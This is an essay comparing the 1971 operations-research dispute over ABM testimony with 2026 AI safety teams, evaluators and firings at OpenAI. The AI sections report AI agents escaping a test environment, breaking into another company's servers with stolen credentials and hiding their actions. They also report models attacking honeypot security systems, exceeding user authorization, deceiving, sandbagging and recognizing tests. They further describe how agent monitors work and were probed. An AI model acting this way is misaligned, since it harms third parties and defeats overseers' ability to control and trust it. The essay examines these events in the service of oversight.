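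The committee ended with a general rule for such debates. Supporters of the ABM should show that it would be desirable in some reasonable set of future circumstances, and opponents that it would be undesirable in all of them. The rule is logically correct, since disproving that the ABM would be desirable in some future requires ruling out every possible future. But it is a poor rule for spending money, because almost any weapon would pass the supporters' test. Insurance also pays off in some futures, as Garwin pointed out, and a buyer still needs to know the price and how likely those futures are.

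R. Stanley La Vallee made a similar objection in a letter. It carries particular weight because he approved of the inquiry and was disappointed that the MIT scientists had refused to help. He thought opponents could not examine every tactic or every possible future. He wrote that the committee's rule would require regulators to approve every drug or none, depending on which side had to provide the proof.

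### Whether the society should have judged outsiders

The White House welcomed the report. On 13 October 1971 Donald Rumsfeld, then a counselor to Nixon, wrote to Robert Machol, the society's president, that he had discussed it with Nixon and that the society had "performed a magnificent service". Senator Henry Jackson, a leading supporter of Safeguard, had already put the critical appendix into the *Congressional Record*. A newspaper column preserved in CIA files, *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*, attributed the findings to a society of about 8,000 scientists. Few newspaper readers would have known that the council had formally adopted only the guidelines.

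Morse protested in the *Boston Globe* that the society had put him in a false position. He wrote that if most members approved, he would have to leave the society, which he had helped to found, because it would have become "a pressure group rather than a scientific society".

Miser and other defenders had a serious case. The opponents had used their scientific reputations to influence Congress, and newspapers and congressional hearings have no referees. Another member, Paul Gottfried, argued that if nobody else reviewed such testimony, the profession had to. Edie thought statisticians were entitled to criticize the statistics of people who did not call themselves statisticians. The committee also gave its draft to the people it criticized and offered to publish their replies. In December 1971 Miser wrote that nobody had shown any of the committee's findings to be wrong.

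Doty claimed that none of the six people the committee criticized considered himself an operational researcher. This was doubtful in Rathjens's case, since a standard directory of scientists listed operations analysis as his specialty. But many of the disputed points, such as whether he had misread a graph, required no special knowledge of operational research.

The stronger objection was to the committee's procedure. It wrote rules in 1971 and published them together with judgments on testimony from 1969. Even Kaiser, who admired the committee's work, called this a breach of propriety and asked the council to admit it. An individual scientist could have published the same criticisms as an article, and the opponents could have answered as equals. But the committee's verdict carried the society's name and could damage careers, so the people it judged needed safeguards that an ordinary author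 does not have to provide.

Opinion of the report mostly followed the earlier division over missile defense. Of the people Doty knew who understood the technical questions well, every opponent of the ABM criticized it and all but one of the ABM's supporters approved of it. Doty saw the dispute as part of an older argument about strategy. Wohlstetter had written in 1959 that the nuclear balance was delicate, and Patrick Blackett had tried to refute him, warning that people might use the same false arguments again as weapons improved.

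Later events did not settle the disputed calculation of how many Minuteman silos would survive an attack, because no attack came. In April 1972 the Federation of American Scientists, in *FAS Charges Administration Misrepresents Soviet Threat*, argued from the administration's own figures that the danger to Minuteman was receding. The following month the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that tightly limited missile defenses.

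### Candor and method

The committee could check Rathjens's arithmetic because he had defended it in public. It had no comparable way to find out what analysts inside the Pentagon had left out of their reports, or why. A professional society can seldom detect pressure from a sponsor, so it is likely to police the errors of method it can find in published work, and the people it faults will tend to be those who spoke openly.

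Garwin gave an example of what the committee missed. The Pentagon's research chief had told senators that he discussed Safeguard with the president's science advisory committee before the decision. Garwin, who sat on the advisory committee, wrote that the research chief did not bring it to them until 17 March, three days after Nixon's announcement. An official's misleading account of whom he had consulted mattered at least as much to Congress as a misread chart. Garwin also suggested that the society examine agencies' budget requests to Congress, which usually went unchallenged.

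Rumsfeld expected the report to make expert witnesses "considerably more careful". Doty agreed that some people might check their calculations, but he thought fewer would be willing to testify. Both effects are plausible, and a careful but timid witness may be less useful to Congress than a frank one who makes small mistakes. Neither man offered evidence of how witnesses had responded.

Rules about method can still help an analyst to be candid. If a manager wants a report to include only the most favorable estimate, the analyst can say that the profession requires checking the alternatives, which is easier than accusing the manager of bias. Gifford Symonds, a member at Berkeley, wanted the society to make clear that anyone who altered a study to reach a preconceived result was harming the profession. But such a rule helps only if the employer respects it or the society will defend people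 who follow it. None of the 19 letters in the journal describes the society defending an analyst against an employer.

Doty preferred to let a congressional committee hire its own small, balanced panel of experts to help choose witnesses, question them and assess conflicting testimony. This would give analysts outside the executive branch a recognized role, and witnesses would face questioners who could follow their calculations.

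*Advice and Dissent*, a book on scientists who advise the government, explains why Congress might need such help. Officials sometimes say that a scientific adviser should keep advice confidential, as a lawyer does for a client. The book objects that this comparison treats Congress and the public as the government's opponents in a case where the government has nearly all the lawyers. An adviser who accepts the comparison may serve the client honestly while the people voting on a weapon never hear the best argument against it.

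### The British argument and later codes

British operational researchers were also arguing about professional status in the 1970s. Ormerod and Ulrich recount that some asked why the field should not set entry qualifications and adopt a code of ethics, as other professions did. A qualification might have helped clients recognize a competent analyst, and a society that controlled entry could have punished misconduct by expelling members.

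But it would have protected candor only if employers had been required to hire qualified members. A hospital cannot replace a doctor who refuses an improper order with someone unlicensed, but a steel company that disliked its analyst's conclusions could give the work to an engineer or an accountant. Entry qualifications might also have excluded the physicists and biologists who had founded the field. Kaiser had noticed a similar drawback in America, since people who ignored their profession's restraints had made some of the advances in engineering and medicine.

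Operational research acquired codes of conduct without becoming a licensed profession. The OR Society's *Ethical Principles* tell British practitioners to work only within their competence, to present evidence "honestly, accurately and without bias", and to identify risks and measure them where possible. These duties resemble those in the 1971 guidelines, and an analyst can usually fulfil them without upsetting anyone.

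Another, more demanding British principle is that practitioners must not knowingly mislead people about their professional work "or allow others to be misled". When Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, told President Truman that a study had approved the B-36 bomber, an analyst in the room who followed this principle would have had to correct Johnson. The principle gives that analyst a reason to speak, but it binds only the analyst, so it does not stop an employer from retaliating.

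Some participants in the American dispute kept working on professional ethics. Engel, who helped write the 1971 guidelines, still cited them thirty years later in his encyclopedia entry on the subject. Gass told the council in 1972 that few professional societies were in a position to investigate anyone's ethics, but according to Ormerod and Ulrich, he later joined other scholars in pressing operational researchers to adopt ethical codes.

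## How AI safety work became a standing function inside companies

Most of the written rules for AI safety work bind the employer, unlike the codes of conduct in operational research. AI companies first wrote such rules for themselves, and laws in California and Europe now require the largest companies to have them. As a result, AI safety teams, the staff who study or limit the harm a company's models could do, now repeat much of their work for every new model.

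Within about two months in 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, delayed one model because of its own test results, abandoned the release of another and dismissed three safety researchers.

### From testing to research

Safety staff test what a model can do before the company releases it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers. In hacking, a Tier 1 model may give no more help than public sources do, while a Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The staff start with automated tests, some of which can help rule out a higher tier. A high score does not prove that the model has reached one, so the staff also consult experts and have people try to break the safeguards.

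OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested the hacking ability of a model called Astra. The model scored 100 percent on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Staff worried that it might have seen some of the answers in training, so they built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in browser software. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also took control of a computer after a well-protected browser opened a single file. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability that none of its earlier models had shown.

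Unlike analysts of nuclear war, these testers can examine what they are judging, but a model may behave differently when it is not being tested. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, was among the first to notice that models were becoming aware of evaluations, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed to OpenAI's oversight bodies in October 2026.

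Safety staff also watch models during training and internal use. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, escaped from a testing environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how they used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and get information they needed for a task. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, which is the kind of work meant to reveal such dangers.

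Until then, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company built afterwards. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written out. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

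Some safety researchers work on longer-term problems. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they act, and a monitor can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. This monitoring is useful only while the reasoning stays legible and reflects what the model is doing. Balesni and his colleague Tomek Korbak both studied how to preserve these conditions, and Korbak investigated why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor this way. Such research can lead to advice against a design that hides the reasoning, which would be unwelcome if the design might otherwise perform better.

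### Who decides

OpenAI's safety staff supply evidence and advice, but other people decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Since September 2024, the committee has also been able to delay a release until the company deals with safety concerns.

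The staff who answer monitoring alerts have more direct power. OpenAI expects them to pause an activity unless they can show that the alarm was false. Similarly, OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold when staff cannot rule it out. OpenAI's rule favors caution, unlike the burden of proof in the 1971 missile defense report. However, the research team also helps decide whether an alarm was false, and it presumably wants its training run to finish.

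OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. Under Anthropic's version of October 2024, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision about deployment. Under Google DeepMind's version of February 2025, plans for handling dangerous capabilities went to internal councils. Neither framework gave the people who ran the tests a veto.

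Who chooses the research is less clear. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. Its focus is severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Staff who worked only from this list would have little reason to study smaller harms that add up over millions of users. But the researchers had some room to follow their own interests. Korbak joined OpenAI to work on monitoring chains of thought, and Balesni promoted agreements between companies on the subject. By their account, senior people supported this work.

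OpenAI has to publish some of its safety results, but its framework doesn't give researchers the right to publish their own version. The American rules for defense research centers don't give the centers that right either. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, left in 2024 and cited limits on publishing as one of his reasons.

### From company promises to legal duties

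AI companies' safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed what it called responsible scaling policies, under which a company decides beforehand which safeguards it will need when a model reaches a given level of capability. Anthropic adopted one in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks, and OpenAI's draws on METR's proposal.

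A company can revise its own promises. In an update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make it harder to relax the rules quietly, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them, while under pressure from a competitor.

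California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new frontier models when they deploy them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects some employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require frameworks, as well as incident reports within 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for similar documents.

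OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the California law and the European code. The framework commits the company to produce several things:

- a report on each covered model, with the results of its risk assessment and the safeguards in place;
- a written justification for accepting the remaining risks, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail;
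- reports to the authorities on incidents that the law covers;
- a decision every six months on whether to update the reports on its most capable models; and
- an assessment of the whole framework at least once a year.

This makes safety work harder to abandon, since a company would still have to produce the documents even if it closed the team that wrote them. But SB 53 does not specify who must do the work or give safety researchers the power to block a release. A company could meet many of these duties with a small staff who run established tests and fill in reports, while doing much less of the research that might show the tests are inadequate.

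OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework and determines which updates are required. The heads of safety and preparedness, the general counsel and other executives can propose changes. OpenAI presents material changes to the board's committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, then publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. Lawyers may focus on what the law requires, while safety researchers may want the framework to cover dangers the law does not mention. But a safety researcher who wants the company to keep a promise has a stronger case when breaking it could be illegal.

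Some of the commitments are loose. OpenAI "may" ask external experts for help, and its ratings for harmful manipulation are still exploratory. It considers a six-month update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This makes sense if the new model will soon make the old report obsolete, but a company that releases models quickly could use the exception often. OpenAI had planned to follow its September 2026 model with another in October.

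### Safety teams that closed

Before these laws, a company could reorganize its safety staff with few outside obligations. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) quotes Jan Leike, one of the departing leaders, as writing that the company's safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

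Within weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a new Safety and Security Committee that he would lead (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, Fortune). The committee would make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions. Its first members were Altman, three other directors, the chief scientist and several executives, including the heads of alignment science, preparedness, safety systems and security. They knew the company's models well, but Altman was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when it became a board committee with authority over releases. Safety staff could then appeal to a committee that the chief executive no longer led.

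More safety researchers left during 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for all of them, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to building AI as capable as people in most kinds of work and was not ready for the consequences. Fortune also noted that researchers who worried mainly about future systems had developed some of the best ways to control existing ones, such as methods to stop them from writing malicious software. A company that lost these researchers therefore lost skills that its products needed.

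Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and prioritizes their work for a while. Executives then lose enthusiasm, commercial incentives take over, and the team's funding shrinks. Some members speak out, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganization. This is a journalist's generalization, and teams that carried on quietly would attract less attention than teams that collapsed.

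OpenAI fits part of the pattern. In 2024 it closed a prominent team amid complaints about its priorities, but it continued its safety research. Wang returned to the company in 2025 and helped lead its program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By 2026, OpenAI had a head of safety systems, a head of preparedness and researchers working on alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend. Whether these people could change what the company did matters more than how many teams it had.

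### The delays of August 2026

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its evaluations of Astra that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made the finding public the next day. The company had already halted some work after the Hugging Face break-in. In all, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores it earns on tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August, while staff tightened security and gathered more evidence about how the models behaved.

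OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A safety team that could only write reports would not have had this effect. But the break-in had harmed another company and attracted wide attention, so OpenAI would have been under pressure to act whatever its staff recommended. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an August article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reported that members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

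That article also mentions security incidents that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. Meta reported that a model under development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly. These disclosures reflected badly on the companies, but they are weaker evidence of candor than an unflattering test result that no outsider could have discovered, because an attack on someone else's system is hard to keep secret.

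OpenAI published one such result on 1 September. Its staff took the hardest tasks from the hacking test involved in the Hugging Face incident and added "honeypots", which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. The model tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests. The staff had turned off the model's usual safeguards, so the figure does not measure how often it would do this in ordinary use.

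Astra made no such attempts, so the result reflected badly on a model OpenAI had already released and well on the one it was about to release. The same announcement called Astra "our most aligned model to date" and said the company would monitor the model's chain of thought. It did not mention the drop in monitorability that Korbak had been studying, although, according to the dismissed researchers, OpenAI's chief scientist said publicly that monitorability was "trending in a negative direction". Safety staff had found both strengths and weaknesses in Astra, and the announcement gave more space to the strengths.

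### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to put an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the update. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing.

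IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorized and on telling them what work it had done. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that the model also showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised Astra for staying within its authorized scope. The testers were right to check the next version rather than assume it would do as well.

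This is better evidence of the safety staff's influence than the August delays. The tests were internal, and neither IANS nor Ray connects the cancellation to harm that the model had done to anyone. OpenAI accepted a clear adverse finding about a product it had planned to release within weeks, and Jain stayed in a position to explain the finding to reporters.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to listen. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Like Blackett's finding on convoys, this one served an aim the sponsor already had. The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a very profitable model behaved well for its users but endangered other people. It is also unclear from the reports who made the final decision, or whether anyone argued for releasing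 the model.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in the same week that it confirmed it had shelved the model. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken its trust (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

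Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published a detailed report in late August. Wang, a program manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing." A petition called Pacing the Frontier, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, later popularized the term.

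Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that Korbak tried to follow the existing ones.

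Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He wrote that he believed the company had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Wang reported a quite different reason, saying OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. In her account, the company had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox, and she could not tell them apart from her own. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

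In the letter, published on 8 October, the three also deny leaking information for an article in *The Information* about a technique behind Astra. They wrote that they had no reason to leak the information, because the article had undermined their efforts to limit designs that are hard to monitor. They had also heard rumors about a shared board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

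OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but ABC News noted that the company gave no more specific reasons. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

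Neither account is complete. The researchers are describing their own conduct, and OpenAI has not published the evidence that would let anyone check it. The company had good reason to guard information about a model that could break into well-defended systems, and it might also have privacy or legal reasons not to discuss former employees in detail. But the phrase "clear policies" directly conflicts with the letter's claim that the policies on outside investigators were still being developed. OpenAI could have addressed this by publishing the rules without discussing the individuals.

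Both sides could be partly right. An employee who speaks every day to an outside investigator may share more than a written rule permits, while managers know and do not object. If the managers later enforce the rule strictly, the company can point to a real violation and the employee can fairly say that the standard has changed. Wang's case fits this explanation less well, because the reason she reported for losing her job had nothing to do with outside investigators. Her case also weakens the idea that all three lost their jobs for talking to METR, unless OpenAI used the email as an excuse.

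None of the three describes OpenAI objecting to a particular finding. OpenAI had also just publicly accepted an adverse finding from its own tests, so it would be strange for the company to punish such findings in general. The two events are easier to reconcile if the company tolerated bad news that stayed inside but objected to how information reached outsiders. Harold Larnder's wartime rules made a similar distinction.

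The dismissals could discourage other employees whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. The three had been out of the company for only about a week and did not say how many people had stayed silent. Still, an employee who did not know what Korbak had done wrong would have trouble knowing how to avoid it.

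The letter asks OpenAI to keep working with METR and to honor Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. It also asks the company not to make models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Written rules would let employees know in advance what they could be fired for. But OpenAI could also write the rules so strictly that employees would need permission for much of the contact Korbak considered part of his job.

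## Whether the same causes act on AI safety teams

No published study appears to compare AI safety teams with postwar operational research, so any comparison is an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how closely the causes match. In either field, an analyst with a single employer may soften a finding. But someone testing a model that people already use has far better evidence than someone predicting a nuclear war.

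### Dependence on one employer

An AI company pays its safety team, supplies its computers and owns its results. RAND could find other clients when the Air Force gave it less work, but a safety team can't offer its services to a rival. The company also sells the models that the team tests, so it may lose revenue for every week that a bad result delays one, whereas the Admiralty lost no income when Blackett showed that its convoys were too small.

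Staff who hold shares in the company also have a personal financial stake. For example, a researcher who owns $2 million in shares and thinks a critical report would lower the company's value by 1 percent would expect to lose $20,000 by publishing it. By contrast, an Army analyst earned nothing extra when the Army bought a weapon.

Shares can also encourage caution. A disaster could make them worthless, so researchers who must hold them for years have a financial reason to prevent one. Researchers who have already sold some may be able to afford to resign. A company could bar its safety staff from owning shares, but if it paid them less as a result, researchers who cared about money would have more reason to work on making models more capable instead.

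*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists the wish to keep a high salary among the reasons employees might withhold information from outside reviewers or alter it. This prediction is plausible, but it draws on earlier research rather than observation of AI companies.

Safety researchers can probably leave their employers more easily than analysts of secret weapons could. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so at least one outside group can afford to hire. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces people's moves between AI companies, charities and evaluators, including that of Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI who now runs Guidelight, a nominally independent AI safety group. Bak-Coleman sees these moves as a threat to the evaluators' independence, but they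 also show that people can leave a company and stay in the field.

A researcher's next employer may still need the previous one's cooperation. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff whom Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, sends to work inside the company. It might reject a researcher who had left OpenAI on bad terms.

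### Penalties for adverse findings

Histories of the postwar centers contain few clear cases of a sponsor punishing a finding, and there have been few at AI companies so far. The October 2026 dismissals are the leading candidate, but the two sides dispute the reasons. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," though a manager's memo is weak evidence of the company's motives.

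OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, had feared that the company would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, had attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. In November OpenAI announced plans for two more assessments with METR.

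OpenAI also publishes unflattering findings of its own. In September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on unexpected or worrying behavior by its models. Its earlier joint work with Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly act against their developers, found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favor what a grader rewards over what users ask for.

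These reports are evidence against a general policy of suppression. But they concern the behavior of models, which the researchers' employer hired them to investigate. A report that executives had released a model too early would be a harder test of whether the employer suppresses findings, and outsiders would be less likely to learn about it.

Safety teams may also come under pressure before they have found anything they could be punished for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits, warns of pressure on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or approve a model early to meet its release date. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises a similar concern about internal auditors. Neither warning establishes how often this happens, and it would be hard to count, because a team that narrows a test may never get the bad result that a broader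 test would have produced.

AI company staff do disagree in public. According to NPR, over a thousand of them, from several companies, signed the Pacing the Frontier petition. But signing with a thousand colleagues is safer than objecting alone, and some executives took a similar position.

### Evidence from those being judged

For safety teams inside companies, the analogy is weakest on access to evidence. They can run a model thousands of times and study records of what it did in use. This puts them closer to Blackett, who had two years of convoy losses to examine, than to the analysts who had to rely on designers' estimates of the B-36. They can also repeat a test under different conditions, which Blackett could not do with a convoy.

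But the model itself can distort the evidence. It may behave well because it recognizes a test. METR warned in October 2026 about AI systems that cover up their misbehavior, and NPR reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they had done during that summer's break-ins. If AI systems also run the experiments and explain the results, staff may judge a system partly by its own account. *Comprehension Audits* proposes checking whether people still understand research that AI has done.

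Abundant data on ordinary use is also less helpful for judging the worst outcomes. No company has records of a model permanently escaping human control, so staff have to estimate that risk from tests and smaller incidents. This does resemble Philip Morse's problem with nuclear war.

Outside evaluators depend on the company for access to its models, information about them and time to test them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, quotes METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR reported "limited access to information about the model". METR also wrote that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging", which means that o3 could have done badly on purpose without METR noticing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that access, information and time are often limited for outside evaluators.

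### Who chooses the questions

Managers influence which questions a safety team studies by setting the release schedule and approving the list of dangers to test for. Without figures from the companies, outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining work is chosen by the staff themselves.

OpenAI has also set priorities for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for them in September 2026. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is reasonable for a security flaw, since early publication would help attackers. Naming priorities can also be useful, because the company may know where its tests are weak. But the company may also leave out subjects it would prefer nobody to examine.

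OpenAI's agreement with METR divides the choice of what to assess. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the first assessment covers one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. Robert Dyson had similar freedom at the peat bog, where he could recommend any change that might raise output.

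### Tests that fix the question

A release test turns a broad worry into a score and a threshold, much as a linear program turns a colliery's purpose into a formula. The research funder Open Philanthropy has argued that tests of dangerous capabilities are "not on track" for the role companies and governments expect of them.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) explains how tests can miss harms. Red teams, which attack a model to find its faults, consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who look for failures they can imagine. Tests before release also can't detect harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The paper concludes that companies' self-evaluation cannot ensure safety. That is true, but no single evaluation can, and an outside team running the same tests would miss the same harms.

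AI evaluators seem to change their methods quickly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Within four months of the break-in, Apollo had agreed with OpenAI to study a model's training and its use inside the company as well. American operational research journals, by contrast, stayed mostly theoretical for decades. Incidents like the break-in probably speed up change, because they show everyone what the tests missed.

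### Rules of conduct

AI safety researchers have no licensed profession to appeal to. A company's confidentiality policy is the closest counterpart to a professional rule that favors the client, and the October dismissals showed that employees can lose their jobs over a disputed breach.

Some laws protect employees in ways that no operational research society could. Illinois will require large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The company will have to send the employee monthly updates and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary. California also protects whistleblowers, but New York's law has no such provisions.

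Outside evaluators are writing their own rules. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff should write down the full details of any conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also covers such conflicts. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organizations, has published a standard for the conditions under which evaluators should work.

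These rules are meant to protect evaluators' independence from the company, whereas the 1971 guidelines for operational researchers dwelt on how hard it is to disagree with a client in public. But a company that dislikes the forum's standard can still choose an evaluator who doesn't follow it.

### Teams that were never independent

A safety team can lose its independence only if it had some to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written safety commitments of 12 companies. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50 percent. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90 percent for having a board committee responsible for AI safety, but no other company scored above 25 percent.

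The scores measure what companies promise, so what they do may be better or worse. Still, a company that never had independent internal review cannot have lost it, and most analysts in British industry had been in a similar position. Some AI safety staff could lose advantages they do have, such as good access to evidence, contact with outside researchers and permission to publish.

Independence may also matter less than power. George Rathjens and the other scientists who opposed Safeguard were free to say what they thought, but they lost the vote. A tester with a routine place in the release process may have more effect despite having less freedom, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. A critic without access to the models would probably not have found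 them in time.

This argument is strongest for dangers that the company has already agreed to test for. Testers working towards a release date have little time to look for new dangers, and their results matter only if managers accept them. An independent critic can raise a danger that no one has listed, although the company may ignore it.

Internal audit might combine some of the advantages of both. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes auditors who work inside the company but report to the board or its audit committee. They are separate from the product and safety teams, and their incentives don't depend on releases. Auditors who came from a safety team would wait before reviewing safeguards they had helped to design. The safety team would thus be reviewed too, which is sensible, because staff who built a monitoring system have their own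 reasons to believe that it works.

### Outside evaluators as arm's-length centers

Like the American defense research centers, METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute employ the analysts, while the organization under study controls access to the evidence. But they generally depend less on that organization for funding than the defense centers did.

RAND depended mostly on Air Force money, whereas METR has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. METR's income comes mostly from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment and office space. Taxpayers fund the UK institute, which is part of the British government.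 Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, which could create a conflict of interest if the companies it assesses became customers.

Bak-Coleman objects that AI money still reaches the evaluators indirectly, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on AI risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others have attacked evaluators for the same ties. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if supposedly independent evaluators of BP and Shell had similar connections.

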